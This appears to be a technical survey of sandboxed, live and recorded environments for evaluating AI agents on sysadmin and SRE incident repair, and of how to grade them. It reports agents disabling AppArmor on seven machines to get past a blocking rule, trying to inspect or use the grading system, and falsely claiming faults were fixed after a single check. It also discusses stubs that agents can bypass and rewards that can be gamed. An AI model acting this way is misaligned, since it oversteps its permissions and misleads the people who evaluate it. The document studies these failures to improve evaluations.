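SchedMD's *Slurm Troubleshooting Guide* says that if Slurm is not responding, the first step is to run `scontrol ping`, which tests whether the cluster's controllers respond. This isn't one of the two requests that the stub handles. If the stub returns an error, a competent agent may conclude that the controller has failed and use its next ten commands investigating.

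An agent investigating a failed service could just as naturally run `journalctl`, which shows the logs that systemd collects. The project's container image is a small Python image with a few added packages but no systemd, so the agent would probably get "command not found", which is a strange result on a machine where `systemctl` works.

The harm from an unsupported command depends on its output. A "command not found" message wastes one step, but an error that resembles a real symptom can mislead the agent. A stub that ignores an unknown option and reports success is worse, because the agent will believe that it has changed something.

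Evaluators can reduce the problem by running several different models through each task, collecting every command that the stubs could not handle, and adding support for the common ones. For the rest, a plain message that the tool is unavailable in this environment is safer than a fake error, but it reveals to the agent that the machine is a simulation. This matters if the evaluation is about the agent's conduct.

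The stubs also depend on software in the sandbox. Most of the cluster's stubs are Python programs, but the official Python image keeps Python under `/usr/local`, which the normal bubblewrap command does not take from the host. The code adds the necessary files only for proot. On the project's own image, the Python stubs may therefore fail to start under bubblewrap unless the task's files include a copy of Python.

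### Real programs behind the stubs

An agent that types the full path of a real program goes around the stub.

In the `disk_full` task, for example, the simulated disk has a capacity of 100 and contains a hidden 100-byte file. The `df` stub compares the two numbers and reports that the disk is full. But `/usr/bin/df` is the real program. It gets its figures from the kernel, so it will report the host's actual disk, which presumably has plenty of free space.

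The agent can notice something odd even without the full path. `ls -l` shows that the file supposedly filling the disk is only 100 bytes long. The agent can also create a new file on the "full" disk without an error, because nothing enforces the limit.

Other tasks have similar gaps:

- In `nginx_crash`, the `ps` stub shows simulated processes, while the real `ps` shows that no web server exists.
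- In `network_broken`, the agent repairs a text file that stands in for the routing table. The kernel's own table, in `/proc/net/route`, doesn't change.
- The real `ping` fails in `network_broken` both before and after the repair, since the sandbox has no connection to anything.

The portal in the cluster tasks doesn't have this problem because it is a real web server, so the `curl` stub and the real `curl` should get the same response.

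Some of the tasks could be built better with a small in-memory filesystem that has a size limit, which a sandbox can attach even without administrator rights on the host. If the hidden file filled that filesystem, the disk would really be full, so `df`, `du`, `ls` and failed writes would all be consistent without stubs. The environment would have to keep one sandbox open for the whole episode, because an in-memory filesystem disappears when its sandbox closes.

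Removing or covering the real program is simpler, but other programs can still get the same information from the kernel. For example, a one-line Python script can read the amount of free disk space without running `df`.

### Correct repairs that the stub rejects

The stubs and the portal in `hpc_outage` accept the route file only if it is identical to the expected text. Real Linux systems are more flexible. Red Hat's *Configuring Static Routes in ifcfg files* explains that a route file can use either of two formats. In the other format, the whole repair fits on one line:

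```
10.10.0.0/16 via 10.10.1.1 dev eth0
```

This describes the same network, gateway and device as the four lines. An agent that writes it has repaired the file correctly for the operating system that the task imitates, but the node stays drained.

Even the expected format allows variation. The template in Red Hat's *Network/Netmask Directives Format* has lines for the address, mask and gateway, but not the device. A file that follows this template exactly would fail, as would one that has the four lines in a different order or includes a comment explaining the change.

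In a live environment, an overly strict grader gives the wrong score but doesn't change how the system behaves. With stubs, the same strict comparison also determines how the simulated system responds. If the agent makes a correct repair in a format the comparison doesn't accept, `systemctl` still reports a failure and the portal still returns a 502. The agent then has good evidence that its repair did not work, and may replace a correct file with a wrong one.

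`network_broken` has an even narrower rule. The file that selects a DNS server must contain the address 1.1.1.1, although any working DNS server would solve the problem on a real machine. The agent has no obvious way to find out that it must use this address.

huggingmenfordays ran into this themselves. An early version of their prompt contained enough detail for the model to copy the answer. After they removed it, they added a rule to the client program that supplies the repairs once the model has looked at the route, the network card and the DNS settings. In their published run with GPT-5.4 nano, this rule made both repairs. The run counts as a success with a full score, but it says very little about whether the model could fix the network.

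A better stub would parse the file as the operating system does, extracting the network, mask, gateway and device from either format, and compare those values with the ones the cluster needs. The environment also has to contain the correct values, for example in the route file of a healthy node, so that the agent can find them.

On a real system, a repair can also be temporary or lasting. According to Red Hat, a route that an administrator adds with the `ip` command is lost when the machine restarts, while a route in the file is kept. A careful administrator might add the route by hand first, check that the node is reachable, and then edit the file. The cluster stubs have no kernel routing table, so they cannot simulate the first two steps.

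### Faults that depend on load or timing

Some faults appear only when a system is busy. A web server may run out of database connections at 500 users, or a program may use up memory over several hours. The simulated cluster has no users, and its services hold no connections or memory, so these faults don't arise there.

An author can approximate a fault, for example by having the portal count requests and return errors after the fiftieth. But the fault then depends only on that counter. Giving the service more memory, adding a second server or reducing the number of users will not help unless the author has written a rule for each of these changes.

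Timing causes similar trouble. When Slurm has drained a node because it couldn't stop a job's processes, Ole (2025) advises administrators on the Slurm users' mailing list to check first whether any of those processes are still there. A process may have been waiting for a slow file server and finished just after Slurm stopped waiting for it, in which case resuming the node is enough. If processes are still stuck, only a reboot will fix the node.

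The right decision depends on processes that a stub would have to simulate, and on whether they finish while the agent is investigating. A test author could write a timer that determines when they finish, but this would make the test somewhat less deterministic.

Ole's command for the second case, `scontrol reboot` with options that make Slurm reopen the node afterwards, would also be a problem. The HTTP server in sysadmin-env treats `reboot` as a destructive command, because rebooting a server without warning usually is destructive. It would probably end the episode with a penalty, even though the repair is correct.

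### Fixed tools in place of a shell

*OS Expert Env*, another hackathon project from 2026, avoids several of these problems by not giving the agent a shell. It offers 35 tools for 15 tasks. The agent chooses a tool and fills in its parameters, and the environment runs the matching function in a temporary directory for that episode. For example, the agent calls `proc.list` to list the running processes.

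With this design, an agent can't use a command that nobody has implemented, and it has no real program to call by its full path. The environment can also check an action more reliably before running it, because a request to change one file's permissions has a fixed form, while a shell command can hide the same change inside a script or a variable. *OS Expert Env* uses such checks to block destructive actions and attempts to gain extra privileges.

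The list of tools makes the tasks easier than real work. In one task, a program has taken another service's port, and a tool called `net.ports` gives the agent a strong hint. In a shell, the agent would have to think of checking the ports and remember which command shows them. It would also have to combine commands, filter long output and recover from its own typing mistakes. Success with the fixed tools is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do the same job in a shell.

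The tools don't have to be simulations. bhavya-x (2026), in *OS_EXPERT_ENV*, describes how the project started with imitations and then replaced some of them with real behaviour from the Linux kernel. In the early version, the agent earned points for fixing problems by accident. Two of the later tasks are good examples of what a stub has trouble imitating:

- **Zombie processes.** A zombie is a process that has finished but remains in the process list because the program that started it hasn't collected its result. Killing it has no effect. The agent has to find the parent program and make it respond.
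- **Deleted files that are still open.** If a program has a file open when somebody deletes it, the file's name disappears but its space stays in use. `df` then reports a full disk, while `du`, which adds up the visible files, finds almost nothing. The agent has to find the program that holds the file.

Both conditions exist in the kernel, so every real tool gives consistent information about them. They also make the reset harder, because restoring the directory does not bring back a zombie or an open file. The environment has to stop the old processes and create new ones for every episode.

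According to bhavya-x, the environment crashed when the agent changed the real firewall. The same change to a simulated firewall only changes a file.

In the project's training, the average reward of a small Qwen model rose from −0.155 to 3.669, but this doesn't show how well the agent learned to repair systems. The agent can earn up to 5 points for a correct repair, up to 3 for investigating in the expected way, and up to 2.5 for careful habits such as making a backup. It could therefore in principle reach the reported average without solving any task.

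### What stubs are good for

Stubs make episodes repeatable. In sysadmin-env, the starting files are always the same, the logs contain no random entries, and the grader reads only files. If two attempts get different results, the agent's commands are normally the reason, apart from the portal problems on a shared or crowded host. This helps GRPO in particular, since with real Slurm services one of four identical attempts might fail just because a node was slow to register.

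Repeatability also makes the tasks easy to test. The project includes a script that runs a known repair for each of the six cluster faults and checks that it succeeds. The result should be the same every time, so a failure means somebody has broken the task. The script doesn't test what happens when an agent tries something else, which is where most of the problems above arise.

Stub programs clearly need few computing resources, although huggingmenfordays give no memory figures for real Slurm services. Their whole server has a budget of two virtual processors and 8 GB of memory, while Fu and colleagues needed eight virtual processors and 32 GB for every cluster in *Incident-Arena*.

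Stubs also let the author decide exactly which symptoms a fault produces, which of them are misleading and which action removes them. Nothing else in the system can fail by chance and distract the agent. A new task needs only a function that writes the starting files, a function that grades the result and any stubs that do not exist yet.

The sysadmin-env team uses this control less than it could. Every episode of `hpc_outage` needs the same four lines, and so does `hpc_munge`. huggingmenfordays rotate the six faults so that the model won't memorise one repair, but it could memorise all six. After enough training, it could write the four lines without reading the broken file. Choosing new addresses for each episode would prevent this and take almost no extra work in a simulation. Choosing them with a fixed seed would still give every attempt in a group the same task.

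A stub works best when its author can list the reasonable actions and say what each should do. This is usually possible for configuration errors, wrong permissions and leftover files, but usually not for faults that involve load, timing or disagreement between machines.

An environment can also combine real services with stubs, as sysadmin-env does with its portal. If the agent is likely to examine one service in many different ways, evaluators can run the real service and use stubs for the machines around it. They then have to restart that service at every reset, but the agent can investigate it with any tool.

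## Live clusters and recorded incidents as alternatives to stubs

A stub can respond only to requests its author foresaw. Evaluators can avoid writing responses by hand by running the real services, or by recording their output during an incident and replaying it to the agent later.

### How a live environment works

Most live environments for agents use Kubernetes. It groups containers into pods, each of which runs on a single machine, and replaces any that fail. Administrators inspect and change the system with the `kubectl` command.

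AIOpsLab and ITBench, from early 2025, were the first widely used environments of this kind. Some of their developers went on to build SREGym, which they presented in May 2026. SREGym sets up a problem as follows:

1. It deploys an application, such as a hotel booking site, with its databases.
2. It starts monitoring tools that collect measurements, logs and traces. A trace records the path of one request through the application's services.
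3. A load generator sends requests to the application, as users would.
4. An injector introduces a fault.
5. The agent gets access to `kubectl` and the monitoring data. It submits a diagnosis, then repairs the system and submits again.

In one problem, Clark and colleagues add an extra "r" to a container image's name, making it `pingcap/tidb-operatorr`. Kubernetes keeps trying to download this nonexistent image, and the pod stays in the ImagePullBackOff state. Because the live cluster generates this status, nobody had to write it for the test or make it agree with the output of other commands.

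AIOpsLab divides an incident into four tasks (detecting it, locating it, finding its cause and repairing it) and scores each separately. SREGym has the agent handle the whole incident, so a mistake in the diagnosis can also spoil the repair.

SREGym's hardware needs are moderate. It can run on a laptop using Kind, a tool that runs each Kubernetes node as a container on one computer. On a laptop with 16 processor cores and 32 GB of memory, it takes less than five minutes to deploy a problem that uses Astronomy Shop, a demonstration online shop.

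Five minutes of set-up per run is still a long time when an evaluation has thousands of runs. Clark and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model on 90 problems, with and without background noise, and ran each test three times, for a total of 2,160 runs. At five minutes per run, set-up alone would take 180 hours of machine time.

### Defects and symptoms

SREGym has 47 kinds of fault, which it can apply to 139 services in 3,623 workable combinations. The 90 problems use 2.5% of these. The injectors work at several levels:

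| What the injector changes | What it imitates |
|---|---|
| Configuration of an application or of Kubernetes | An administrator's mistake |
| Application code | A software bug |
| The results of system calls | Operating system and hardware faults |
| Disk sectors | A failing disk |
| The number of client requests | Overload |

Configuration and code faults are defects that an agent can correct, unlike the symptoms that chaos engineering tools produce. Clark and colleagues found that one such tool produces all the faults in MicroRemed, another benchmark, and those in 6 of ITBench's 36 reliability scenarios. AIOpsLab and ITBench also run their fault injectors as pods that an agent can find and disable, whereas SREGym hides its injectors.

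The distinction is less clear for hardware. In one SREGym problem, a database crashes because its disk reads fail intermittently. Three agents made three attempts each without noise, and no diagnosis scored above 0.22 out of 1. The agents blamed the application or its users. Clark and colleagues criticise them for never checking the kernel's log or the disk's own health record. But software creates these errors and the physical disk is fine, so its health record would probably show nothing wrong. A sensible test could therefore give an agent evidence against the right answer, much as the real `df` contradicts the stub in sysadmin-env's `disk_full` task.

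### A metastable failure, step by step

A metastable failure is an overload that continues after its original trigger has gone. SREGym creates one in its hotel booking application:

1. The injector gives calls between services a time limit of 50 milliseconds and allows 30 retries.
2. The load generator sends 3,000 requests per second, which leaves the system with little spare capacity.
3. The injector briefly puts extra load on the processors. Replies now take longer than 50 milliseconds, so the calling services give up and try again.
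4. The extra load ends, but the retries keep the services too busy to reply in time. More calls fail, which causes more retries.

In the worst case, each call turns into 31 attempts, so if every request needed just one call, 3,000 calls per second would become 93,000. In a live cluster, real queues and retries produce this cycle without anyone writing rules for it.

SREGym's metastable problems combine a bad application setting with a limit on the application's processor time or memory. The limit produces no errors, so the agent has to look for it in the configuration. No agent identified both parts. In one run, Codex found the limit but dismissed the application setting as a side effect.

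According to Clark and colleagues, a full repair removes the limit and restarts the application. Some agents got the system working again by correcting the application setting and restarting the affected services, which cleared the accumulated retries but left the limit in place.

In a related problem, a bad setting makes every service spend too much time clearing unused memory. One agent instead blamed a nonexistent network rule, which it said was delaying traffic to a single service by 150 milliseconds in each direction. That kind of fault is typical of chaos tools, which the benchmark mostly avoids.

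### SREGym's results by agent and type of failure

The table shows the share of runs in which the agent both diagnosed the failure correctly and repaired it. Stratus is built for operations work, while Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents. The first four result columns are from runs without noise.

| Agent and model | Problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench (34) | Similar new problems (43) | New kinds of failure (13) | All 90 | All 90, with noise |
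|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% | 27.4% | 26.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% | 53.3% | 45.9% |

These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably score higher. The gap between types of failure is more informative than the scores. Every combination did much worse on the new types, which include hardware faults and metastable failures.

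The noise consisted of two temporary, low-impact disturbances every five minutes, such as a restart of an unrelated pod. Agents often assumed that the first oddity they found was the cause. In one problem, the shop's front end lacked an environment variable, but neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected it. Stratus blamed another service's low memory limit instead. A simulation with only one thing wrong, such as `hpc_outage`, gives an agent no practice in ruling out such distractions.

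### Overlapping faults in SRE-Marathon

*SRE-Marathon*, from September 2026, keeps one system running and injects about 60 faults over the course of an hour, at an increasing rate, followed by 30 minutes without new faults. On average, about six faults are active at once. Nobody tells the agent when a fault begins. Every two minutes it gets a turn of up to 110 seconds, with the full history of alerts and any notes it has saved.

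Some of the faults are code changes that look reasonable and pass the service's own tests. The agent can revert such a change or write a fix.

The score credits progress through three stages. For each fault $f$ in the set $\mathcal{F}$:

- $a_f$ is 1 if the agent links the fault's alerts to an incident.
- $b_f$ is 1 if it names the right service and the faulty item, such as a setting or piece of code.
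- $c_f$ is 1 if it repairs the fault while the fault is still active.

All three are otherwise 0. If the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as deleting the benchmark's part of the cluster, $d$ is 1 and the score halves:

$$100\left(1-\frac{d}{2}\right)\frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{a_f+a_fb_f+a_fb_fc_f}{3}$$

An agent that linked every fault to its alerts and did nothing else would score 33.3. The best of ten methods, which combined fixed rules for grouping alerts with one model call per turn, scored 41.3. The second best, a fixed script that uses no language model, scored 33.5.

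No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults, probably in part because the environment removes each fault after four to twelve minutes. The median successful repair took about 7 to 13 minutes, depending on the method. In one run, Claude Code identified the right service but tried three other changes before the correct one. The environment removed the fault two minutes later, before the repair had taken effect.

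One agent did better in runs with fewer faults. It completed all three stages for 16.7% of faults in runs with five faults, 6.7% in runs with ten, and none in the full runs. The shorter runs also differed in other ways, so the number of faults may not be the only reason.

A live system can also show whether an agent does harm. SRE-Marathon measured failed and slow requests and compared them with those in a run where no agent acted. One method increased this harm by about 50% with Kimi K2.5 but reduced it by 6.5% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

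The main experiments used a five-node Kind cluster on one virtual machine with 16 virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. Slow disk writes made the cluster unstable on this machine, so the developers kept Kubernetes' own database in memory.

They also record each run and calculate its score from the recording. Anyone can check the score later without repeating the run, even though the agent worked on a live system.

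### Recorded incidents in Cloud-OpsBench

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cloud-OpsBench*, let the agent itself work from recordings. They provide 754 incidents with 57 types of fault, and produced each recording in three steps:

1. Software agents injected a fault into a real four-node Kubernetes cluster.
2. They checked that the expected symptoms appeared. Kubernetes sometimes hides a fault by recovering from it, for example by moving a pod to a healthy node. Of 800 planned faults, 46 failed to produce stable or diagnosable symptoms, and the team dropped them.
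3. A program ran 12 diagnostic tools against the broken system, with all the arguments that made sense for it, and saved the output.

The tools include ones that list pods, fetch logs, test connections and show source code. An incident in the smaller application, which has 11 services, averages 599 saved responses and 3.46 MiB. For the larger one, with 41 services, the averages are 1,708 responses and 8.75 MiB. The whole collection should therefore fit in less than 7 GB.

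When an agent asks for a service's recent logs, the environment checks the request, puts its arguments into a standard form and returns the matching saved response. If there is no saved response, the agent gets an error or an empty result. An empty result could mislead the agent, because on a real system it can be an important clue. For instance, a Kubernetes service with no pods behind it has an empty list of endpoints.

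All 12 tools are read-only, so the agent cannot try a repair. Allowing repairs would require a separate set of recorded outputs for each action the agent might take. If a service selects pods by the wrong label, for example, the agent could correct the service, relabel the pods, restore an earlier version or make the problem worse. Wang and colleagues therefore ask the agent only to identify the faulty component and the type of fault.

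The agent cannot watch the system change either. The saved logs and measurements have timestamps, so it can see how the incident developed, but a repeated query always returns the same answer.

The fixed evidence makes it easier to check how an agent reached its conclusion. In one case, a service was set to select pods labelled `shipping_service`, but the real label was `shippingservice`. The agent correctly reported a mismatch without looking at the pods' label. GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis on incomplete evidence in 33.1% of cases with the smaller application and 29.4% with the larger one. Wang and colleagues examined 100 such investigations by three models and found real gaps in the evidence in 95. In the other five, the agent had proved the cause in a valid way that the scoring did not recognise.

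The best model diagnosed 78% of incidents correctly in the smaller application, and a different model did best in the larger one, diagnosing 68% correctly.

Clark and colleagues criticise *Cloud-OpsBench* for using a chaos tool. The tool produces processor load, network delay and packet loss in 76 of the 754 cases, and the other cases contain real defects. In the larger application, however, all the cases rated hard come from the tool. GPT-5 diagnosed 88% of the easy cases there, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, and no model exceeded 29% on the hard ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that faults injected this way leave no explicit clues. Models may score low on the hard cases partly because there is no defect to find.

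### The dispute over recordings

Clark and colleagues advise evaluators to use live environments rather than snapshots. They argue that a snapshot reduces troubleshooting to sorting through logs and so doesn't test the skills a benchmark should measure, which are forming hypotheses, probing the system and observing its response. This criticism only partly applies to *Cloud-OpsBench*, where the agent chooses each query based on earlier answers but can't test a hypothesis by changing the system.

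Recorded environments test diagnosis but not repair, and SREGym's results suggest that this omission matters. After a correct diagnosis, agents repaired the system in 68–89% of runs, depending on the agent and the noise, and they still did so in 22–62% of runs after a wrong one. Some applied a standard remedy without understanding the cause, while others saw that the failure persisted and revised their diagnosis. Without noise, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

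In *SRE-Marathon*, the gap between diagnosis and repair was far larger. The top-scoring method located 49% of the faults and repaired less than 2%.

The argument for recordings is that a live incident never repeats exactly. Wang and colleagues point out that traffic, pod placement and retries already in progress can make the same injected fault milder or more severe. Two agents tested in separate runs may therefore face different incidents. Repeating the runs improves the average but does not give both agents the same evidence.

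Wang and colleagues argue this from how such systems work and do not measure the variation. One of SREGym's results supports their concern. On the 13 problems with new kinds of failure, Claude Code succeeded in 11 of 39 runs (28.2%) without noise and 19 of 39 (48.7%) with it. Noise is unlikely to have helped, so chance is a more plausible explanation for the difference. Some of that chance variation may come from the model's own choices, though, and a recording would not remove it.

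Recordings also save a lot of machine time. Wang and colleagues tested 11 models, which would make 8,294 episodes if each model attempted all 754 incidents once. On live clusters, five minutes of set-up per episode would add up to almost 29 days of machine time. With recordings, the team creates each incident only once, and later tests need no cluster.

Clark and colleagues have the stronger case for testing whether an agent can repair a system, because diagnosis scores are poor predictors of repair success. Recordings are better for comparing two versions of an agent's diagnostic method, because differences between live runs could easily hide a small improvement. Stubs are as repeatable as recordings and also let the agent attempt a repair, but they return only the result their author expected.

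### Real Slurm daemons on one machine

Evaluators can also run a cluster's real software without a separate machine for each node. Kind does this for Kubernetes, and Slurm can do it if the administrator builds it with the option `--enable-multiple-slurmd`. According to the manual page for `slurmd`, a Slurm daemon (background program), the `-N` option starts the daemon under a chosen node name, so several copies on one machine can emulate a larger cluster.

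Slurm's *Frequently Asked Questions* covers running multiple copies of a Slurm daemon in its section on test environments. An older version of the answer says this is useful for testing, that each copy needs its own port, and that its file paths should include the node's name.

On the Slurm users' mailing list, sami (2026) set out to simulate 1,024 nodes on one Ubuntu machine in *Technical Update*, and another user recommended running several copies of `slurmd`. Sysadmin-env needs only one or two nodes, so memory may be less of an obstacle than its developers believe. They could check by measuring the memory used by a Slurm controller, munge and two copies of `slurmd`.

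Real daemons would correct several of the stubs' errors in `hpc_outage`. The agent would have to resume the drained node with `scontrol`, commands such as `scontrol ping` would work, and the controller's information about a node could be out of date.

The planted fault would be harder to reproduce. Copies of `slurmd` on one machine normally share its network, so they can reach one another regardless of what `compute-01`'s route file contains. For the broken route to have an effect, each node would need its own network namespace and a program that applies the file's settings. A wrong port in Slurm's configuration would be simpler to plant. Either way, the nodes would share a kernel and a clock.

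Slurm's *Containers Guide* covers running users' jobs in rootless containers, which ordinary users can start without administrator rights. It doesn't cover running `slurmd` itself in them to keep the nodes apart. The job containers have to use the host's network, so they can't represent nodes with separate network faults, and parallel episodes could compete for ports, as sysadmin-env's portals do. The guide's instructions for systems with AppArmor also include switching off the restriction on unprivileged user namespaces, which Ubuntu 24.04 turns on by default.

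`slurmd` normally runs as root so that it can start each job under the account of the person who submitted it. In an unprivileged sandbox with one usable account, it could run jobs only for that account.

Resetting real daemons takes more work than deleting file changes. The environment has to stop them, restore the controller's saved state, start them again and wait for each node to register. This would probably take seconds instead of milliseconds, which is still a small part of an episode that can last ten minutes.

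## Grading the final state of the system

State-based grading scores an episode by the condition of the system after the agent finishes. In `hpc_outage`, the grader reads the route file and the cluster's state file and ignores anything the agent wrote about its repair. Anthropic makes the same distinction in a January 2026 engineering article, using the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may tell a customer it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists.

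A grader can also use other evidence:

- **The agent's answer.** The grader compares a short answer, such as the name of the broken file, with a stored one. This is cheap and repeatable, but it shows only that the agent found the fault.
- **The transcript.** A person or a second model reads the agent's commands and output. This can reveal a risky action that left no trace in the system. However, judges can disagree widely. When four models read the same 2,272 transcripts from *Incident-Arena* for signs of cheating, they flagged between 15% and 68% of them, as Fu and colleagues report.
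- **The diagnosis.** The grader decides whether the agent's explanation names the right cause. SREGym does this with a language model and a checklist, in addition to checking the repaired system.

The final state can reveal errors that don't show up in the agent's report or in what a user can see. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, describes a case in which the agent reported success and everything a user could see was correct, but the agent had stored one database field as the wrong data type. Only a database check that included data types found the error.

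### Wrong repairs after a correct diagnosis

A grader that checks only the diagnosis can greatly overrate an agent. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with R2Act, a set of 302 incidents from a demonstration online shop on Kubernetes. Given an incident's logs, events and measurements, the model has to name the faulty service and the type of fault, then choose a repair by specifying an operation, a target and any necessary details. The repair counts as valid if it is on the incident's list of acceptable repairs.

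Qi and colleagues tested five models with retrieval, which adds relevant reference text to the prompt. The models named the right service in 91.4–99.7% of incidents but chose a valid repair in only 36.8–60.3%. Even when a model correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, 39.5–62.0% of its repairs were invalid.

DNS faults had the largest gap between diagnosis and repair. Each model found the right service in at least 88% of them, but none produced a valid repair. Restarting the service, for example, does not fix a broken name lookup.

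Some of the gap comes from formatting errors. Of the five models' 755 invalid repairs, about 68% used the wrong operation, and another 30% used a plausible operation but left out or misstated something the format required. Qi and colleagues also tested a fixed rule that receives the correct diagnosis and applies a standard repair for that type of fault. Its repairs were valid in 59.9% of incidents, almost the same as the best model's 60.5% after a correct diagnosis. The service and fault type alone evidently aren't enough to choose the repair.

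Qi and colleagues then carried out one model's repairs on a live cluster, and all 146 valid repairs restored the service. But the researchers counted a recovery only if the repair was already on the list, so the results don't show whether any of the other 156 would also have worked. A state-based grader would have checked the service after every repair, listed or not.

R2Act also gives the model only one choice. SREGym's agents, by contrast, could see that a repair had failed and try another.

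### The health score in `hpc_outage`

Sysadmin-env's grader turns the state of the cluster into a number between 0 and 1, which huggingmenfordays call its health. Let $R$ be 1 if the route file is correct and $N$ be 1 if the state file lists `compute-01` as idle. Both are otherwise 0. The health is

$$H = 0.30R + 0.30N + 0.40RN$$

The episode starts with a health of 0. Correcting the route file raises it to 0.30. Restarting `slurmd` then raises it to 1, because the agent gets 0.30 for the idle node and 0.40 for having both parts right.

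The server gives a reward after every command:

$$r_t = (H_t - H_{t-1}) + K_t - 0.01$$

Here $H_t$ is the health after command $t$, and $K_t$ is a bonus for the first use of certain diagnostic commands. The 0.01 is a penalty for each command. A destructive command instead scores −1 and ends the episode.

When the rewards are added up, the intermediate health values cancel:

$$(H_1-H_0)+(H_2-H_1)+\dots+(H_n-H_{n-1}) = H_n-H_0$$

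The health part of the total therefore depends only on the system's health at the start and end of the episode. An agent can't raise its total by repeatedly breaking and repairing the route file. It gains 0.30 for the first repair, loses 0.30 when it breaks the file, gains 0.30 for the second repair, and incurs a penalty for every command.

Suppose an agent investigates thoroughly, corrects the route file, and forgets to restart `slurmd`:

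| Command | Change in health | Bonus | Charge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `sinfo` | 0 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| `curl` to the portal | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| `ssh compute-01` | 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| `systemctl status slurmd` | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| `cat` on the route file | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| `printf` with the correct text | 0.30 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

The total is

$$0.28 + 0.30 - 0.06 = 0.52$$

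More than half of this score comes from the repair, and nearly all the rest comes from typing the right diagnostic commands. The server recognises those commands by their text, so the agent earns those points whether or not it uses the output.

The node is still drained at this point, so the episode continues. If the agent uses up its 90 commands without achieving anything more, the total falls to −0.32. The project's baseline client, which runs a model through the tasks, treats a negative total as 0 and a total above 1 as 1.

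### Why success and shaped reward need separate figures

A shaped reward gives credit for partial progress. It helps in training because a model that almost never completes a repair can still learn which attempts came closer, but it is a poor measure of how often the agent succeeds.

Compare the agent above with one that repairs the cluster completely but needs 80 commands. If the second agent earns bonuses for `sinfo`, `ssh` and reading the route file, its total is

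$$1.00 + 0.18 - 0.80 = 0.38$$

The agent that left the node drained scores higher (0.52) than the one that fixed the cluster (0.38). Averaging obscures the results further, because a mean score of 0.52 over ten episodes could come from ten unfinished repairs or from about five complete repairs and five failures.

An evaluation should therefore report the share of episodes in which the whole repair succeeded, and give the shaped score separately if it is useful. In Sysadmin-env, the Gymnasium wrapper returns 1 for a complete repair and 0 otherwise, while the HTTP server returns the shaped reward. For training, the project's *reward functions* file defines six separate signals, including one for solving the task and one for partial progress.

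The project's zero-reward bug came from confusing the two measures. The training code used the shaped reward for a single command to decide whether the agent had solved the task. According to the formula, the restart that completes `hpc_outage` earns 0.69. (The peak of about 0.4 that huggingmenfordays report matches the final step of `nginx_crash`.) A single command could reach the required 1.0 only by making the entire repair and also earning a diagnostic bonus.

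The progress signal had a related fault. The server did not send the grader's health value to the training program. The corrected code uses the grader's own verdict on whether the task is solved. Running the reference repair through the training code and checking that the solve signal was 1 would have exposed the problem before training.

The baseline client still infers success from the shaped reward. It counts an episode as successful if the last command earned a positive reward and the agent had at least one command left. An agent that completes the repair with its 90th command, the last one allowed, therefore counts as a failure.

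### Rejecting a valid repair

The exact-text check in `hpc_outage` rejects correct route files whose format differs from the expected text. Under the scoring formula, neither the route nor the node then counts as repaired, so the health stays at 0 even though the repair would work on a real machine.

In a live environment, a grader can avoid this by testing whether traffic reaches its destination, so any working configuration passes. Fu and colleagues mostly grade behaviour this way. They decided not to grade whether the agent named the right fault, because matching its wording against fixed patterns proved unreliable.

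### Accepting a temporary repair

A system can work when the grader checks it and fail again later. For example, a grader that tests the connection once will pass a manually added network route that disappears at the next restart.

One remedy is to restart the affected service or machine before grading. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this for some of the infrastructure tasks in *InfraBench*. In a network task, they found that some agents corrected the running system's settings without saving them, so a restart could undo the repair.

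Fu and colleagues tested a more difficult case, in which no repair could last. They changed one task so that an outside process, which the agent could not reach, put the fault back about once a second. In 11 of 17 episodes, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault, each time after a test write to the database happened to succeed before the fault returned. The grader watched the service for longer and failed all 11. In all 17 episodes of the unmodified task, the agent repaired the fault and correctly reported the repair.

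The agents in this test based their claims on a single successful check, which was not enough evidence. A grader also needs more than one check, and how long it must monitor the system depends on the fault. Three minutes of monitoring will not detect a memory leak that takes hours to stop a service.

In sysadmin-env, waiting longer would make no difference, because nothing in the simulated cluster changes by itself.

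### Missing damage elsewhere

The grader for `hpc_outage` checks only two facts, so an agent could delete unrelated files on the login node and still get full health, unless its command matched one of the server's patterns for destructive commands.

To detect such damage, a grader has to record what should stay the same and check it afterwards. *InfraBench* checks, for example, whether the original data are intact and other machines are still reachable. One of its tasks comes from a real incident at a university computing centre that uses Pelican, a system for sharing research data between sites. A host's new identity did not match the central registry, and the mismatch blocked users' traffic. Some agents corrected the mismatch but made another machine unreachable.

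Investigating a fault can also do damage. In another task, an agent has to recover a database from its write-ahead log, a file of changes that the database has not yet merged into its main file. Opening the database can start an automatic clean-up that removes the evidence needed for the recovery. Of the 18 tested combinations of agent program and model, 13 made this mistake in at least one attempt. The safe order is to copy the log before running diagnostic tools.

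A final-state check can still miss a dangerous method. In two *InfraBench* attempts, agents switched off the AppArmor security system across seven machines to get around a single rule that blocked an installation. A grader that checks only the installed service would miss this. Gao and colleagues therefore also have a language model review the agents' commands. They had logs for 515 of the 648 attempts and retained 27 flagged commands out of 16,511. Of the 27, 22 involved attempts to inspect or use the grading system, three were destructive file operations, and two were the AppArmor cases. An attempt with no flagged commands was not necessarily safe, because the review may not have covered every command.

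### Testing the grader with a known repair and with no action

Evaluators can test a task with two scripted episodes. The first applies a known repair, called the reference solution, and must pass, while the second does nothing and must fail.

If the reference run fails, the task may be impossible, the grader may have a bug, or a service may start too slowly to pass. If the run with no action passes, the fault may never have been planted, the system may have recovered without help, or the grader may pass everything.

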